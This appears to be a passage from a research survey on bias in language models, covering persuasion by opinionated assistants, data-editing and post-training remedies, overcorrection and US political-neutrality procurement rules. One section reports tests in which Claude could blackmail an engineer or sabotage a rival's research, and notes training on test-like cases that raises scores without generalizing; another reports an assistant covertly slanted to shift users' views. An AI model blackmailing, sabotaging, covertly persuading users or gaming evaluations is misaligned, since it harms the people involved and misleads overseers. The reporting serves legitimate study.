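An assistant may also influence what its users believe. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers randomly assigned them to write alone, with a version of GPT-3 that generated text arguing yes, or with one that generated text arguing no. Both the posts and the answers to a later survey shifted toward the view in the assistant's text.

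*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with AI stop searching their memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the assistant's suggestions. However, Jakesch and colleagues used hidden instructions to give the assistant a strong slant, to test whether such influence was possible. In addition, their topic was social media rather than a group of people.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose traits for men and women, first alone and then with advice. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote character descriptions to accompany the advice. Advice that reinforced gender stereotypes amplified participants' own stereotyping, and advice that challenged the stereotypes reversed it. The effect was large, but participants had the advice in front of them, so they may have followed it without changing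 their beliefs.

There is little evidence about how long such effects last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants soon after the writing task, and the hiring experiment measured choices only while the recommendations were on the screen. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people repeat a biased system's errors when they later work without it, but that system classified invented medical images and did not involve language or social groups. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which examples that contradicted a stereotype reduced implicit bias for a short time, but lasting change proved difficult. One session with a biased assistant may be just as unlikely to leave a lasting prejudice, though years of daily use might have a different effect.

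### Measured and inferred harms

The evidence is strongest for immediate reactions and weakest for the lasting damage that worries critics most.

| Harm | What researchers have measured | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Demeaning replies | Speakers' ratings of two old models | That speakers lose confidence or stop using assistants |
| Loss of a regional style | Changes in texts from a single session | That people write differently without AI or come to think less of their own culture |
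| A false impression of the writer | Readers' guesses, trust and opinions | That writers gain or lose jobs and friends as a result |
| Discrimination in hiring | Choices in a simulation | That real applicants lose jobs |
| Prejudiced beliefs | Opinions about social media, and choices of traits made with advice | That users become more prejudiced against a group |

The inferences in the last column are plausible, but the résumé field experiment is a reason for caution, because help with English in that experiment led to more actual hires. An employer could measure discrimination equally well by randomly showing or hiding a model's recommendations for real applications and comparing whom its managers hired.

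## Trials of remedies: what happens when a suspected cause is changed

An attempt to remove a bias also tests what causes it. If a developer changes one step and the bias shrinks, that step can influence the output, but the bias may have started elsewhere. For example, Google's August 2026 fix to its search summaries probably left the model's associations unchanged, and prompts to preserve a writer's voice reduced erasure without changing the models. Trials that change the suspected source give better evidence about the cause.

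### Swapping pronouns during pretraining

Yahia and colleagues found only a correlation between word patterns in training text and stereotypes in models. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, reports a more direct test. The researchers took four of the models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and repeated the last 7% of pretraining from an earlier checkpoint. They used the same text in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones.

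The retrained models showed less gender bias on CrowS-Pairs and on WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to jobs by gender stereotype. Their performance on a general language test hardly changed. On WinoBias, the largest model went from favoring stereotyped answers to favoring the opposite ones. Since only the pronouns differed, this is strong evidence that the training text affects this kind of bias. The result also shows that a bias can still change late in pretraining, even though Yahia and colleagues found that models acquire most of it early.

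But the swap went in only one direction, so it did not balance the text. On a test with equal numbers of men's and women's jobs, a model that always answered "she" would score 50% and look unbiased.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) changed pronouns in a short stretch of Olmo 2's pretraining text and retrained the model on it. They chose WinoBias sentences that the model understood only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In one run, they made pronouns feminine in documents that mentioned the stereotypically male jobs in those sentences. In a separate run, they made pronouns masculine in documents that mentioned the stereotypically female jobs. Both edits reduced the bias in the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions. The retraining covered only 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, early in pretraining, so it is unclear whether the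 effect would last.

Documents that mention two things together may not be the only source of an association. In an experiment on facts, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document in a stretch of training text that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris." The models learned fewer of these facts, but their accuracy was 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a simple guessing rule. They may have learned the rest from earlier text or from chains of documents that linked the two halves indirectly. Resnik's argument about indirect links suggests that the same may be true of stereotypes.

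### Editing the text for fine-tuning

Because repeating part of pretraining is expensive, researchers in many trials edit a smaller collection of text and fine-tune an existing model on it. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, did this with a collection in which women made up 28% of the mentions of men and women. They removed 13,452 sentences that their software classed as stereotypes and wrote versions of about 80,000 others with the sexes swapped. Together, these changes reduced the imbalance between the sexes by 63%.

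They fine-tuned three models on the edited text. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of the same text without the edits. Many earlier studies had compared the debiased model only with the original, which left it unclear whether an improvement came from the edits or from fine-tuning on any text. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the job rows, the model completed sentences such as "The nurse is a …" 100 times each, and the percentages are calculated from the reported imbalance scores.

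| Measure for Llama 3.1 8B | Before fine-tuning | Unedited text | Edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the stereotyped sentence on CrowS-Pairs (50% is neutral) | 64.1% | 60.3% | 62.5% |
| Gender bias on BBQ questions without enough information (0 is neutral) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |
| Women's share in jobs stereotyped as women's | 71% | 60% | 74% |
| Women's share in jobs stereotyped as men's | 21% | 20% | 47% |
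| Correct answers on a common-sense test | 60.0% | 53.6% | 54.6% |

Compared with the original model, the edited text seems to reduce bias on both standard benchmarks. But the unedited text reduced it more, so the edits cannot take the credit. (On CrowS-Pairs, the two fine-tuned models differ by only 7 of 320 pairs, which could easily be chance.)

For the job completions, by contrast, the control did not produce the same change. The edited text more than doubled women's share in the men's jobs, but it also slightly raised their already high share in the women's jobs. In the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, women reached about 65% even in the men's jobs. The edits had made the text mention women more often, and the models then mentioned women more often too, whatever the job. The text clearly influenced the job completions, although the standard benchmarks showed little sign of it.

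Gender is also the easiest attribute to edit. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with "he," but writers seldom mention a person's religion unless it matters to the sentence. Exchanging a few words cannot turn a description of a Hindu wedding into one of a Muslim wedding. A reviewer checked 100 sentences that a simple program had processed for religion and found that the program had made the right decision in only 6. A more cautious program was right in 46, but it found only about 1,200 sentences it could change.

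A newer method may avoid some of the awkward sentences. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) uses a large model to write swapped examples with more context, then discards those that the smaller model being trained rates as poor. The method reduced gender bias on benchmarks without harming the smaller model's language ability.

### Post-training that overlooks race

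In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama 3 70B with the assistant Meta made from it. Both models had the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

When the model was asked directly whether it agreed that "black" is related to, for example, a revolver and "white" to a wallet, post-training reduced agreement with such statements from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model was only asked to match the words "black" and "white" with other words, the share of answers that linked "black" with guilt, weapons or unpleasant words rose from 64.1% before post-training to 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral.

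Sun and colleagues think the assistant reads "black" and "white" as colors in the matching task, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism has no effect. Its answers were almost the same when the prompt said that the words were colors. Measurements inside the smaller 8B models fit this explanation. The pretrained model represented the two words about equally as races and as colors, while the assistant represented them mainly as colors.

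One test of the explanation replaced the 8B assistant's activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the phrase "Race: black and white." This lowered the biased share from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as races lowered it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning also reduced agreement with openly prejudiced statements, but some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time. The activation swap isolates the suspected cause better, because the fine-tuning examples also taught the model facts about discrimination.

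The rise from 64% to 91% may overstate how much post-training strengthened the association. A pretrained model often fails to follow instructions, and any random answers would pull its score toward 50%. Its score of 49.6% on the direct questions looks close to chance.

It is also debatable whether an answer about colors is biased against people. English uses "black" for many bad things, as in "blacklist," and revolvers are often black. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant linked the Black names with the negative words 38.5% of the time, less often than chance. The experiment therefore shows that the protection can depend on whether the model detects that a prompt is about race, not that post-training made the model more prejudiced against Black people in general.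 This dependence might also explain why preference tuning hardly changed models' responses to African American English.

### Toxic text that makes a remedy work better

Removing every example of a problem from the training text could backfire if a model has to recognize the problem to avoid it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this for toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small Olmo models on C4, a filtered web corpus, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They then tried several remedies, including *steering*, which shifts a model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. The table gives the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the models' responses to prompts that mention demographic groups.

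| Remedy | C4 only | With 10% toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Training on toxic text from 4chan made the untreated model more toxic but the treated models less toxic. Preference tuning lowered the toxicity score by 22 points in the model trained on 4chan and by 2.5 points in the model trained without it, so how much it reduces toxicity depends on the model's earlier training data. Probes of the models' activations showed that the model trained on 4chan distinguished toxic from harmless text more clearly, which may explain the difference.

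This result concerns toxicity, as scored by a classifier, in models with a billion parameters. A stereotyped story can be polite, so a similar trial with stereotypes might turn out differently. The benefit of steering also began to shrink above 10% toxic text. A developer who releases a pretrained model without any remedy would still have good reason to filter out toxic text.

### Training on the test

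A remedy can also improve a test score without improving much else. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe such a case at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer or sabotage a rival's research. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, and its rate of misbehavior on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

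In another set of examples, users asked for advice about their own ethical problems and the assistant explained its reasoning, but the assistant faced no dilemmas itself. Training on these examples worked as well on the original test as 28 times as much training on test-like cases, and it gave the best overall result in the audits.

None of these tests measured stereotypes, so the study cannot show how far training against bias carries over to new situations. It gives another reason to distrust a good score on a familiar test such as BBQ, since the developer may have trained the model on similar questions. Researchers could measure this by training one copy of a model on BBQ-style questions and another on conversations that explain why a stereotype is unfair, then counting the stereotypes in stories that each copy writes.

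### Overcorrection

Some remedies harm the groups they are meant to protect. An early study, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu and colleagues, 2021), showed that methods for making models less toxic also made them worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. The toxicity data behind these methods associated the dialect and the group names with abuse, so the methods suppressed both. The models tested are long out of date, but the C4 blocklist, another remedy, introduced bias in a similar way.

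The best-known overcorrection involved images. In February 2024, Google's Gemini drew historical figures with implausible races and sexes. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for cases that should not show a range. Variety is a defensible default for a request such as "a nurse," because the user has not said who the nurse is, but not for a portrait of the American Founding Fathers, whose race and sex are known.

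Text models can make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten models on 16,000 questions about when groups should get different treatment. US law, for example, makes men but not women subject to a military draft, so a model that gives both the same answer is wrong. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognizing such differences. A matched-pair test that counts every difference between two answers as bias would also give a better score to a model for telling a woman she could be drafted.

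### Who decides what is neutral?

The Gemini images became part of a political dispute about what an unbiased model is. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and attributes the changes to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ahead of accuracy. Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

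The order's complaint about historical images is sound, since the images were false. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to in AI models. One of Sun's fine-tuning examples included the statement that Black and White employees often experience workplace ethics policies differently because of unequal enforcement. Training on such statements reduced bias by Sun's norm but could count as adding bias by the order's.

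The neutrality principle also covers only what developers do on purpose. A stereotype that a model learned from web text would not violate it, but might violate the truth-seeking principle if it distorted a factual answer.

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less political bias than the company's earlier models. OpenAI tested the models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The "thinking" version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view.

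The 30% is the change in the average score, not in the number of biased answers. The older models scored at most 0.138 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the improvement was about 0.04 or less. One of the tested models was also the grader, and it may have favored answers like its own. OpenAI tested the models in US English and left out answers that used web search.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual replies showed signs of political bias. But most requests have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, as many as 1% of the replies to those requests could show signs of bias. The evaluation did not measure stereotypes about groups of people, so GPT-5 could do well on it and still assume that a sewage cleaner is a Dalit.

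Critics disagree about which way the models need to move. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) notes that politicians of both parties had demanded proof that models are unbiased. In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt led users to see many models as more neutral and to trust them more. Developers can therefore measure perceived slant, but users may also see an accurate answer as slanted.

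Hagendorff objects to treating left-leaning tendencies as a fault. As quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*, Hagendorff thinks researchers who do so are in effect arguing against the principles that make models helpful, honest and harmless. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns against presenting conservative values as neutral, but it also rejects building alternative systems to be less "woke." It points out that neutrality has no widely accepted definition and concludes that developers can reduce political bias but not eliminate it.

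The government has since turned the order into purchasing rules. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second. Vendors must provide a usage policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. Agencies may also ask about pretraining, post-training and the results of bias tests. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures, and the rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them. In May 2026, the Department of Energy issued *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026) to instruct its contracting officers on applying the rules.

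In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomes the rules' aim but doubts that they will achieve it. The rules require agencies to revise existing contracts only where practicable and do not require vendors to name their data sources. Hickok also criticizes the government for expanding its use of xAI's Grok after civil society groups, including Hickok's own, had submitted examples of the model's conspiratorial answers.

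Hickok mainly objects that vendors test their own models. One test that OMB suggests compares a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics, much as researchers compare answers to prompts with different names or dialects. A vendor that designs its own pairs decides which two requests should get the same answer.
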